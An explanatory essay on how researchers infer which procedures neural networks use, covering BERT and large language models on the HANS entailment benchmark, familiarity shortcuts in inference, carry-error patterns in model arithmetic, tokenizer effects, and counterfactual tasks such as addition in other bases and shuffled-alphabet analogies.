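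BERT could hardly tell valid conjunction pairs from invalid ones. In the valid pairs, the heuristic gives the right answer: "The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors" does entail "The secretaries saw the actors". BERT answered "entailment" to 77% of these pairs and 61% of the invalid ones, compared with 98% or more on each of the other four valid overlap templates. This suggests that BERT was mostly just less likely to answer "entailment" when the sentence contained "and", rather than that it partly understood conjunctions.

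Conditional clauses gave a different result. BERT always accepted "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran", but it rejected about half of the clauses that followed words like "if" and "unless", so it did distinguish between these words. However, it never rejected the main clause, and always concluded from "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" that the lawyer danced.

A better candidate for BERT would be lexical overlap with a few exceptions triggered by particular words. Since that candidate was made to fit these results, it would need testing on new templates, with words that HANS doesn't use.

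### Missing signal or missing capacity

The networks might have failed because they couldn't represent the grammar, or because too few MNLI examples required them to use it. To find out which, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the networks.

BERT and ESIM now scored 100%, after rounding, on the pairs that contradict the heuristics, and SPINN scored at least 90%. DA reached only 26% on the lexical overlap pairs. It has no information about word order, so it did lack the capacity. For the other three, the training data was probably the main problem. BERT had also done well in another researcher's tests of subject-verb agreement, which is hard to get right without distinguishing subjects from objects.

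But a network can get 100% by memorising templates, so the researchers also withheld six of the thirty templates at a time and tested the networks on those. BERT scored 100% on subject-object swaps it had never seen in training, but it failed on passives. When the training data included only invalid passive pairs, BERT got 0% on the valid ones, all of which it had got right before the extra training. When the data included only valid pairs, it got 0% on the invalid ones. It had apparently learned to give every passive sentence the same label. The extra training had replaced one shortcut with another, and accuracy far below chance revealed the new one too.

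Longer training can help, as well as more data. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT on MNLI for the usual three passes, and it answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS. They note that training for more than ten passes improves the HANS results significantly. So MNLI contains some of the missing signal, but a network can reach its usual test score long before it uses that signal.

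### A hundred BERTs

The 2019 results came from one trained copy of each network. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI a hundred times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small final layer that chooses the label. The copies scored almost the same on MNLI, between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

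The runs differed widely on HANS, where accuracy on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On pairs like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" and "The doctors saw the manager", it ranged from 4% to 76%. The original 0% on swaps was therefore partly bad luck, and a second run might have made the problem look much milder.

Some failures were stable across copies. No copy scored above 4% on invalid passives, or above 3% on the main clause after words like "if" and "unless". Performance was also stable where the heuristics give the right answer, with every copy averaging at least 93% for each heuristic. So it's fair to say that BERT trained this way fails on passives, but a claim about swaps applies only to the copy tested. Outputs rule out algorithms for a particular set of weights. Extending the conclusion to a whole design takes many training runs, and the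 ordinary test score doesn't predict how much those runs will differ.

Results still vary between random seeds. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for discovering shortcuts automatically, retrained BERT with three random seeds. Accuracy on the invalid lexical overlap pairs averaged 9.5%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. Training against the shortcuts that the method found raised the average to 54%. That rules out pure lexical overlap, but random guessing would score about the same, so it isn't evidence that BERT now used the grammar.

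Some evidence suggests that the hundred copies fall into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a 2023 paper, describes earlier work that grouped them by whether their training had ended in the same "basin", a region of possible weights in which the training error stays low. Grouping them by lexical overlap score gave essentially the same division. If the copies do fall into two groups, small chance differences early in training may determine which kind of procedure a copy learns.

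### Did anyone find the heuristic inside?

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, looked for the shortcut heuristics by removing parts of a BERT trained on MNLI. When they removed 70% of its components, what remained still got 74–76% on MNLI but behaved almost exactly as the heuristics predict on HANS. They repeated the removal with different random seeds and at different sizes, and nine attention heads, the components that pass information between words, survived every time. Four of these heads link words that occur in both sentences, which a network needs to do to detect overlap.

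The heuristic was there, but it wasn't a separate alternative to the correct procedure. If it had been, removing its heads should have improved the HANS scores. This copy of BERT got 87% of subject-object swaps right, more than any of the hundred earlier copies, apparently because it had trained for longer. Removing three of the nine heads cut that to 3.6%, while the MNLI score fell by only three points. The heads that detect overlap evidently supply information that other heads need to work out when overlap is misleading.

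A list of candidates that includes only "lexical overlap" and "correct grammar" can miss an algorithm that checks for overlap first and then looks for reasons to overrule it. HANS can rule out either listed candidate as a full description of a network's answers, but it can't rule out this combined algorithm. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, but they caution that much larger models may work differently.

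### Larger language models on HANS

Large language models usually do the task from a prompt, without being trained specifically on MNLI. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight of them on 3,000 HANS pairs for each heuristic and reported accuracy separately for the valid and invalid halves. GPT-4 correctly classified 100% of the invalid lexical overlap pairs, 74% of the invalid subsequence pairs and 80% of the invalid constituent pairs, along with at least 96% of the valid pairs. These results rule out all three heuristics as its general method, although it still made many errors on the invalid subsequence pairs.

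Pairs on which the shortcut gives the right answer matter just as much as pairs on which it fails. Mistral-7B got 96% of the invalid lexical overlap pairs right but only 54% of the valid ones, so its high score on the invalid pairs reflected a bias against answering "entailment" rather than a mastery of word order.

The prompt can also change whether a model appears to use the shortcut. With no examples in the prompt, LLaMA2-Chat-70B got 67% of the valid lexical overlap pairs right and 41% of the invalid ones, which is close to guessing. With the same weights and three examples from MNLI in the prompt, it got 100% and 3.6%, close to what the heuristic alone would score. ChatGLM3-6B went to 100% and 0% with the same kind of prompt, but it scored 36% on ordinary MNLI questions, so it may just have been answering "entailment" to everything.

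Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that examples had the opposite effect. The Llama 3.1 and Mistral models they tested did poorly on HANS without examples and much better with a few, and the larger models did best. The source of the examples might explain the difference. Madaan and colleagues apparently took them from each benchmark's own data, so a HANS prompt could include pairs that break the heuristics, whereas three random MNLI pairs would almost never include one. They also found almost no trace of HANS in the training text of two models they trained themselves.

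More recent scores are harder to interpret because they combine the two halves of HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. The heuristic, guessing, or a habit of answering "no" could each produce that score. GPT-4o scored 82% in tests by Min and colleagues. When they added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell from 91% to 75%. The graphs exaggerated small differences between sentences, which made the model more likely to answer "no". This helps on HANS, where many wrong answers are a mistaken "yes".

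GPT-4o is an old model, so its score is a poor guide to what current models can do. Developers have mostly stopped reporting tests like this. Madaan and colleagues noted in 2024 that, of the papers announcing major language models, only GPT-3's had included any NLI benchmark.

### Judging the hypothesis by whether it's familiar

Large models could also use a shortcut that HANS was not designed to catch. They are trained on an enormous amount of text, so they might answer "entailment" whenever that text suggests the hypothesis is true, regardless of the premise. HANS can't test for this because its sentences are about unnamed doctors and lawyers, and the training text can't show whether those sentences are true.

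In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) built a test that a model should fail if it judges entailment by whether it believes the hypothesis, ignoring the premise. They first asked the model whether each hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it the premise. They then replaced the premise with a random one about the same people or things. For example, "George Bush is a politician from Texas" follows from the premise that he was governor of Texas, but not from "George Bush resided in Texas". The correct answer was now nearly always "no", though a manual check found that about 10% of the new premises happened to entail their hypotheses.

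LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when they had called the hypothesis true. These ratios are good evidence that familiarity affects the answer. They also rule out familiarity as the whole algorithm, since a model that used only familiarity would answer "entailment" for every hypothesis it had called true and for no others.

GPT-3.5 also recognised fewer of the valid inferences, 55% instead of 92%, when the researchers replaced the original names with other well-known names of the same type. The logic of the sentences was the same, so a model that relied only on logic should have done equally well.

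With the names masked, the models relied more on another shortcut, comparing how common the two verbs are. Rarer verbs often have narrower meanings, so "sprint" entails "run" but not the reverse. A model can therefore get many pairs right by answering "entailment" when the premise has the rarer verb. With random premises and masked names, the three models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise had the rarer verb.

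Rebalancing an NLI training set wouldn't necessarily remove the familiarity shortcut. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this shortcut comes from the general text that models train on first. An older shortcut, guessing the label from the wording of the hypothesis alone, comes from quirks in the NLI datasets.

Newer models do much better on a related test. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested fourteen models on syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). It compared each answer with whether the conclusion followed from the premises and with whether the conclusion was believable. Six models judged the logic correctly more than 95% of the time. The answers of Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, matched believability more often than logic, by 14.5 percentage points,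 as expected if it used the shortcut.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 47.9 points in the opposite direction, and its agreement with believability was close to chance. A model that follows the logic perfectly will agree with believability only as often as the two labels coincide, so the paper's interpretation of this near-chance agreement as difficulty in judging plausibility seems wrong.

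## Reading error patterns in arithmetic

When a network gets a sum wrong, we can often work out which step failed from which digits are wrong and how far off they are. A wrong answer on HANS is harder to trace because it is a single label that many different failures could produce.

Researchers used error patterns to infer children's arithmetic procedures long before they did so for neural networks. In 1978, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton modelled pupils' subtraction as the correct procedure with a step replaced by a faulty one, then searched for the faulty version that reproduced a pupil's answers. For example, a pupil who writes 52 − 37 = 25 may be subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in every column, in which case they would also write 81 − 46 = 45.

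### Looking one digit ahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models, which write a sum from left to right, anticipate each carry by looking only at the next column to the right. Let *t* be the total of the digits in that column, and *k* the number of numbers being added. The largest carry that could come into the column from further right is *c*_max = ⌊9*k*/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. The rule then picks one of these two values at random, with equal odds, as the carry out of the column:

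⌊*t*/10⌋ or ⌊(*t* + *c*_max)/10⌋.

For sums of two numbers, *c*_max is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add up to 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, so the rule carries 1 and correctly writes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 as the first digit of 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 and 10/10 to 1, the rule picks one of the two carries at random. Half the time it writes 3 as the first digit instead of the 4 in the correct answer, 402.

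With two numbers, a total of 9 is the only one that forces a guess. So the researchers wrote five sets of a hundred sums each, covering the ways a carry can or can't reach the hundreds column. They tested Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which both write one digit per token. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right:

| Example | Tens digits add up to | Carry from the units? | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
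|---|---|---|---|---|
| 231 + 124 | less than 9 | no | 100% | 100% |
| 236 + 125 | less than 9 | yes | 100% | 99% |
| 252 + 163 | more than 9 | no | 100% | 99% |
| 246 + 155 | exactly 9 | yes | 77% | 81% |
| 256 + 142 | exactly 9 | no | 71% | 86% |

This pattern excludes longhand addition with occasional random mistakes, which should fail about equally often in every row. It also excludes a general weakness with carries, because the second row has a carry that doesn't increase errors and the last row has many errors but no carry.

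But the same table also rules out the lookahead rule as written. If the models were guessing at random whenever the tens digits add up to 9, they would score about 50% in the last two rows, and they did much better. Biased guessing doesn't explain the scores either. A network that can't use the units column when it writes the hundreds digit has to treat 246 + 155 and 246 + 152 alike, because only the units differ. If it carries 60% of the time, it gets 60% of the sums like 246 + 155 right and 40% of the sums like 246 + 152. Whatever the bias, the last two rows should add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral and 167% for Gemma, which is too far above 100% to be chance with a hundred sums per row. So both models were using some information from two columns away, but not reliably.

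### The predicted accuracy was wrong

Baeumel and colleagues also use the rule to predict how often a model will get the first digit right on ordinary sums. Two digits can add up to any of 19 totals, from 0 to 18. The rule is always right for 18 of them and right half the time for the other, so they predict an accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%. They report that the models' scores match this almost exactly. Gemma got 97.1% with no worked example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, and Mistral got 94.6% and 97.5%.

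But the 19 totals aren't equally likely. Of the hundred possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and only one adds up to 18. With random digits, the rule requires a guess on 10% of sums, so it should get 95% right. The test had 5,000 sums, so the sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points. Three of the four scores are therefore too high for the rule, and only Mistral's 94.6% fits.

The original match seems to come from two mistakes that roughly cancel. Counting every total once makes the ambiguous sums look about half as common as they are (5.3% instead of 10%). Assuming a coin toss on those sums makes Mistral's error rate on them look about twice as high as it was (50% instead of 26%). The predicted overall error rate (5.3% × 50%) and the actual one (10% × 26%) are therefore both about 2.6%.

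The five carry sets are much better evidence, because they don't depend on how common each kind of sum is. They also test where the errors fall, whereas any procedure that gets about 2.6% of first digits wrong would have matched the overall prediction.

Adding more numbers makes the problem worse, because larger carries become possible. With four numbers, *c*_max is 3, and the rule has to guess whenever the column total ends in 7, 8 or 9. The paper again counts each possible total once and predicts 88%. With random digits, the last digit of the total is equally likely to be anything, so 30% of sums are ambiguous and the prediction should be 85%. In general, each extra number up to ten costs the rule five percentage points. Here are the predictions next to the models' accuracy on the first digit, with no worked example in the prompt:

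| Numbers added | Paper's prediction | Prediction with random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| 3 | 93% | 90% | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 88% | 85% | 79% | 83% |
| 7 | 72% | 70% | 51% | 36% |

When given one worked example, the models stayed closer to the predicted curve. But I don't expect this decline in accuracy to rule out many algorithms, since almost any procedure makes more mistakes when there are more numbers to add.

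The paper also treats the prediction as a ceiling on what a model with one digit of lookahead can score, but that holds only if the model guesses uncertain carries at random. Suppose the tens digits of four numbers add up to 17. The total reaches 20 only if the units digits add up to at least 30, which happens about 2% of the time, so the better guess is that it doesn't. If the tens digits add up to 19, any carry is enough, and there is one about 93% of the time. The guess is difficult only when the tens digits' total ends in 8. A network that always picked the likelier carry would get about 95% of first digits right with four numbers, without looking any further ahead. "One-digit lookahead" is therefore too vague to test until someone specifies how the network guesses.

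Baeumel and colleagues also looked inside the models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read information out of activations, to recover the digits of the answer while the model was writing the hundreds digit. The probes recovered the tens digit much better than the units digit, which they got right less than 24% of the time (guessing would give 10%). The researchers conclude that the models ignore the units column at this point. However, the hundreds digit depends on whether the units column produces a carry, and the answer's units digit doesn't show whether it does, since 7 + 5 and 1 + 1 both end in 2 but only 7 + 5 produces a carry.

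Finding a carry with a probe wouldn't have shown that the model used it, either. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B, but replacing those activations with ones from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the predicted answer in 64 attempts.

### A carry with noise in it

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a candidate that uses every column to the right, but imprecisely. It divides the nearest column's total by 10, the next by 100 and so on, then adds the results and rounds the sum down to get the carry. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the sum is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02, so the carry is 1. They call the unrounded sum the "carry potential".

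If the network computed this number exactly, it would always be right. The proposal is that its estimate contains random noise with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation σ. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate across a whole number. If δ is the part of the carry potential after the decimal point, the probability of an error is about

*Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ),

where *Q*(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. Errors should be common when the potential is close to a whole number and very rare halfway between.

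Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The error rate rose and fell as predicted, with a best-fitting σ of about 0.05, and the formula explained 80% of the variation. About 93% of the wrong digits were off by one, but that doesn't favour this candidate over the lookahead rule, which also gets the carry wrong by one.

Sums like these do separate the two candidates:

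| Sum | Carry potential | Error rate, coin-toss lookahead | Error rate, noisy carry (σ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 + 250 | 0.90 | 50% | 2% |
| 144 + 255 | 0.99 | 50% | 42% |

The lookahead rule treats both sums alike because the tens digits in each add up to 9. The units digits matter a lot under the noisy carry.

The noisy carry also fits the earlier results better. With σ at 0.05, it predicts about 68% accuracy when the tens digits add to 9 and a carry arrives from the units, and 76% when no carry arrives. Mistral scored 77% and 71%, respectively. These are fairly close, given that the noise level comes from a different model adding longer numbers.

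However, the best-fitting value of the candidate's free noise parameter, σ, rose from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. If researchers can refit the noise each time the task gets harder, a decline in accuracy can't count against the candidate. The pattern also looked different at the first and last digits of the answer.

### The same candidate fails on multiplication

Long multiplication involves adding up partial products, so a network might make the same kind of carry error when multiplying. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) checked this in *Close enough?* on 16,991 multiplication problems with five small models. For Qwen3.5-2B on pairs of two-digit numbers, the noisy-carry explanation fitted worse than a flat line.

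Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong 3,542 times, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong and right digits were both odd or both even. With random wrong digits, this would happen about 44% of the time. Being off by one always changes an odd digit to an even one or the reverse, so at most 7.3% of these errors can be off by one. That rules out a carry that is off by one as the main cause of errors in the tens column. In the two highest columns, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one, so a single kind of error can't explain the errors in every column.

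The units column shows why the baseline matters. There, 89.8% of wrong digits had the correct parity, but the expected figure was already 79%. The baseline is this high because three quarters of products are even, since a product is odd only if both numbers are odd, and the model mostly wrote even digits in that column.

The tens-column pattern was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B, at 69.5%, although that model got more problems right overall (61% against 56%). Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B didn't show the pattern. Both had low accuracy, so they may have been guessing too often for any pattern to appear. The result therefore doesn't establish how language models in general multiply.

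### Sums of up to a hundred digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) studied larger models and longer numbers. They asked each model to add two random numbers and write only the answer, with a hundred sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Its few errors came from not using the code tool or from miscopying the result.

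The researchers then defined two kinds of error precisely enough for a program to detect them.

A misalignment error is an answer that would be right if one of the numbers were shifted sideways. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011. If the first number moves one place to the left, the sum becomes 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that starts with 567900 counts as a misalignment error. The program tries shifts of up to ten places in either direction and requires the first six digits to match. A random answer would pass about 0.002% of the time.

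A close-carry error is a missed or extra carry from a column whose sum is just at or just below the threshold for carrying. The program finds the leftmost wrong digit and adds up the column to its right, including any carry into that column. If the sum is 9 and the wrong digit is one too large, the model carried when it shouldn't have. If the sum is 10 and the wrong digit is one too small, the model missed a carry. Using the leftmost wrong digit makes sense because the model generates every later digit with that mistake in its input.

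| Model | Errors of either kind | Most common shift | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 3 places | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | varies in direction | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 place | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 place | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. So two models with similar accuracy can fail at different steps.

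Close carries are good evidence against some versions of longhand addition. Claude Opus 4.1's errors don't fit two of them. If a model used longhand and sometimes wrote a random wrong digit, only about 2% of its errors would look like close carries. If it instead sometimes forgot a carry, whatever the column added up to, about a quarter of its errors would look like close carries, and it would never carry when a column added up to 9.

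We can't tell from the close-carry errors as a group whether a model uses the lookahead rule or the noisy carry, because the definition of a close carry combines cases that the two treat differently. A column can reach 10 because its own digits are 5 and 5, or because they are 4 and 5 and a carry arrives. The lookahead rule always gets 5 and 5 right but has to guess on 4 and 5, while the noisy carry can fail on both. Splitting the errors into these two cases would be an easy test to run on the existing answers.

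Misalignment errors rule out an algorithm that starts from a good estimate of the total, at least on the sums where they occur. A model using such an estimate wouldn't begin its answer to 555555 + 123456 with 56, because the total is close to 680,000. On these sums, the first digits must come from combining individual digits or groups of digits. Almost any column-by-column procedure remains possible, as long as its step for matching digits is unreliable.

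These two kinds of error leave 37% of GPT-5's mistakes and 44% of Gemma's unexplained. Some of the remaining mistakes were runaway answers, at least 50% longer than the correct answer. A candidate algorithm that predicts only misalignments and close carries is incomplete for these models.

### Tokens can look like an algorithm

GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers had a length divisible by three. It's hard to think of a procedure for adding digits that would work better on 30-digit numbers than on 29-digit ones, but the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, could explain the difference. It splits a number into groups of three digits from the left and puts any remaining digits in a shorter token at the end. So 123456 becomes 123 and 456, while 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, which doesn't match the grouping in 1,234,567.

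The misalignment errors of GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 all rose and fell with a period of three. Bie and colleagues found no such period in the models with single-digit tokens. They inferred Claude's three-digit tokens from how Anthropic's token count rose as numbers got longer. The usual shift of three places in Claude and GPT-4o also fits three-digit tokens, since it is an error of one token.

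However, long tokens don't explain misalignment in general, because the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. The evidence only connects the tokenizer to the periodic pattern of the errors and the size of the shift.

Tokenization can also hide the errors that an algorithm would otherwise produce. Llama-3-8B reads and writes three digits as one token, and it scored at least 99% on all five of the carry sets that gave Mistral and Gemma trouble. Those scores don't rule out the lookahead rule for Llama, because it writes the whole three-digit answer at once and so never has to write one part of the answer before another.

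Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave Llama six-digit sums, whose answers take two tokens. Accuracy on the last digit of the first token was high when a carry came directly from the next column, and dropped sharply when it came from two columns away, as in 111,382 + 111,634. This shows that Llama has a similar weakness at the boundary between tokens, but not that its lookahead is exactly one digit. The test had no matching set in which the next column adds up to 9 and no carry arrives, so we can't tell whether Llama is guessing or habitually leaves out the carry.

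The simplest way to check for a tokenizer effect is to write the same numbers differently, such as with a space between digits, and see whether the error pattern shifts. If the errors move with the token boundaries, they are poor evidence about how the network does arithmetic.

### Whether one error makes another likelier

Bie and colleagues also asked whether a model's close-carry errors are independent. Suppose it gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, regardless of how it did on the others. A sum with *n* close carries then comes out right with probability

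(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a sum of two 75-digit numbers has about 15. If *p* is 2%, the model should get 0.98¹⁵, or 74%, of such sums right.

Many other procedures could produce 74% accuracy, so the researchers looked at where the first error occurred. If each close carry fails independently with probability *p*, the probability of getting exactly *i* close carries right and then failing is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁱ. If *p* is 2%, a first error at the fifteenth close carry should be about three quarters as common as one at the first. A model that used a perfect procedure on 74% of sums and a broken one on the rest would have the same accuracy, but if the broken procedure always failed at the first close carry, all the first errors would occur there.

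They tested this on sums with exactly 15 close carries, choosing *p* for each model to match its overall error rate. The positions of the first errors were often close to the prediction, especially for Gemma 3 27B. This excludes the imaginary model with two procedures and any procedure that gets steadily less reliable as it moves along the number. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, which makes sense if the models have to look ahead to find a carry, because few digits are left by then.

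Independence doesn't explain why a carry fails. This pattern could come from the noisy carry, a lookahead rule that usually gives the correct carry, or several imperfect mechanisms working together. Researchers have found such combinations inside some smaller models.

### Newer models make too few errors to read

The models that Bie and colleagues tested have been superseded. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, ran newer ones on October 31, 2026, with 20 sums at each length:

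| Model | 100 digits | 300 digits | 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20/20 | 18/20 | 19/20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20/20 | 19/20 | 17/20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20/20 | 18/20 | 9/20 |

All three were also perfect on shorter sums. A score of 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 86%, so the table doesn't show that they never fail at 100 digits. A 1,000-digit sum has about 190 close carries. Even if all three of Claude's errors at that length occurred at close carries, the independent-error formula would put *p* below 0.1%.

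Mohsenvand let the newer models reason at length before answering, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the older models. A model that writes out its working can add from right to left and never has to guess a carry. We therefore can't tell from these scores whether the newer models have a better way of adding without written steps or are just writing the steps down.

There are also very few errors to sort. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 made seven between them, and their wrong answers differed from the correct ones in 1 to 637 digits. Nine of Gemini's thirteen errors came from running out of tokens rather than from mistakes in the arithmetic. To get enough errors from models this accurate, a researcher could use much longer sums or make the models answer without intermediate steps. Removing those steps may also change the procedure a model uses, so the results would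 apply only to how it adds when it has to answer immediately.

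## Changing the input in ways each candidate must respect or ignore

When a network makes almost no mistakes, we have no error pattern to study, but we can still change its inputs and see how its answers respond. In a perturbation test, we make a change whose effect on each candidate algorithm's output we can predict.

The equal-counts rule for brackets uses only the number of brackets of each kind, so rearranging a string can't change the rule's answer. A network that accepts `(())()` and rejects `())(()` is therefore not using it. The same two answers rule out every other algorithm that uses only the counts, including those nobody has thought of. The researcher doesn't need to know which string is balanced, because the test only compares the network's answers with each other.

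### The principle as equations

Let *A*(*x*) be a candidate's output on the input *x*, let φ(*x*) be the property of the input that the candidate uses, and let *T* be a change to the input. If the change preserves the property, it can't affect the output:

if φ(*T*(*x*)) = φ(*x*), then *A*(*T*(*x*)) = *A*(*x*).

Other changes should alter the output in a predictable way. If *U* is the corresponding change to the output, then

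*A*(*T*(*x*)) = *U*(*A*(*x*)).

In addition, swapping the two numbers must leave the sum unchanged, and renaming the digits must rename the digits of the sum in the same way. Writing π for the renaming, a general procedure has to satisfy

*A*(*a*, *b*) = *A*(*b*, *a*) and *A*(π(*a*), π(*b*)) = π(*A*(*a*, *b*)).

For example, if p, q and r stand for 2, 3 and 5, then p + q must be r. If a network sometimes makes mistakes, the equations apply to the probability of each answer, so we compare error rates over many attempts.

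A test like this only helps if the candidates make different predictions. The lookahead rule and the noisy carry both work from column totals, which are the same in either order, so swapping the numbers can't separate them from each other or from longhand. The swap could rule out a patchy lookup table that contains 36 + 59 but not 59 + 36. A stricter test would swap the digits in only one column, turning 147 + 255 into 157 + 245. Every column total stays the same, so if a network is reliably better at one of these sums, it must be using something besides the totals.

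### Addition in other bases

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one default assumption changed, so that the general procedure still works but recalling the usual answers doesn't. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, wrote counterfactual versions of eleven tasks and gave them to four models of the time. One task was adding two-digit numbers in different bases. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries when it reaches nine, so 36 + 48 is 85 instead of 84. GPT-4 had these results on 1,000 sums per base:

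| Base | Plain prompt | Asked to think step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82% | 60% | 98% |
| 9 | 23% | 39% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 11 | 38% | 57% | 91% |
| 16 | 63% | 74% | 100% |

These scores rule out two extreme candidates for GPT-4. One is a memorised table of decimal sums, applied in every base. It would get at most about a quarter of random base-8 sums right, because the two bases give the same answer only when no column adds up to eight or more. The other is a procedure that takes the base as a parameter and works equally well in any base.

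Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to 10, yet GPT-4 did worst on them with the plain prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to how common each base is in the training text, since programmers often use bases 8 and 16. Base 9 doesn't seem inherently harder than base 8.

But a drop in accuracy in base 9 doesn't rule out longhand addition as pupils learn it, which combines a general carrying procedure with a memorised table of single-digit sums. In base 9, 36 of the 81 single-digit sums have different answers from the decimal ones. A network could have the right rule for carrying at nine and still use the memorised decimal sum 6 + 8 = 14, when the base 9 answer is 15.

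Worked examples in the prompt closed much of the gap. Sixteen examples raised GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, and a single example raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60% to 97%. Most of the original failure therefore came from lacking something a few examples can supply, such as the new digit sums or a clear idea of the method.

Wu and colleagues also see a sign of memorisation in how slowly accuracy fell in base 10 as the numbers got longer. Between two digits and four, it fell from 98% to 83%, while accuracy in base 9 fell from 39% to 15%. However, a less reliable procedure would also decline faster. If GPT-4 gets each base-9 digit right 62% of the time, it should get 38% of two-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums right, very close to its actual scores. (It did better than this on three-digit sums, with 32% instead of 24%.)

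### Checking that the model understood the change

A model may fail a counterfactual task because it ignored the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, the number after 18 is 20, but a model still working in decimal would answer 19.

GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time in base 9. If a two-digit sum requires interpreting the base correctly three times and nothing else goes wrong, GPT-4 should get at least 73% of the sums right (0.9³), so misinterpreting the base can't explain the whole drop. The 2023 version of Claude passed only 48% of the checks. Its score of 0.2% on the sums is much weaker evidence about how it adds, because it may have been misinterpreting the base.

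The result was clearer in chess. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 was 88% accurate at judging whether four-move openings were legal. When the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, its accuracy fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though it correctly answered every comprehension question about the new positions. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not judging legality by tracking where each piece stands and checking each move against the rules.

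A good score on a counterfactual task can also mislead. It rules out recall alone, but if the change is easy to undo, the model may have undone it and then used recall. Wu and colleagues' logic task replaced familiar words with unexpected ones, and a model could solve it by putting the familiar words back. A model could similarly convert base-9 numbers to decimal, recall the decimal sum and convert it back.

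### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A dispute about analogies shows that a drop can be hard to interpret. In a letter-string analogy, the prompt shows "a b c d" changing to "a b c e", and the model has to change "i j k l" in the same way. The expected answer is "i j k m", with the last letter moved one place forward in the alphabet.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 could solve many kinds of text analogy about as well as people. Hodel and West, and then Lewis and Mitchell, responded by testing models on shuffled alphabets. If the alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j, and the rule is to replace the last letter of a string with the next letter in the alphabet, "f z t n" should become "f z t j". The models did worse than with the ordinary alphabet, and both pairs of researchers took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by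 analogy and relied on similarity to their training data.

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) offered a different explanation. They argued that solving these problems requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models are bad at counting items in a list. A model could therefore understand the analogy and still pick the wrong letter.

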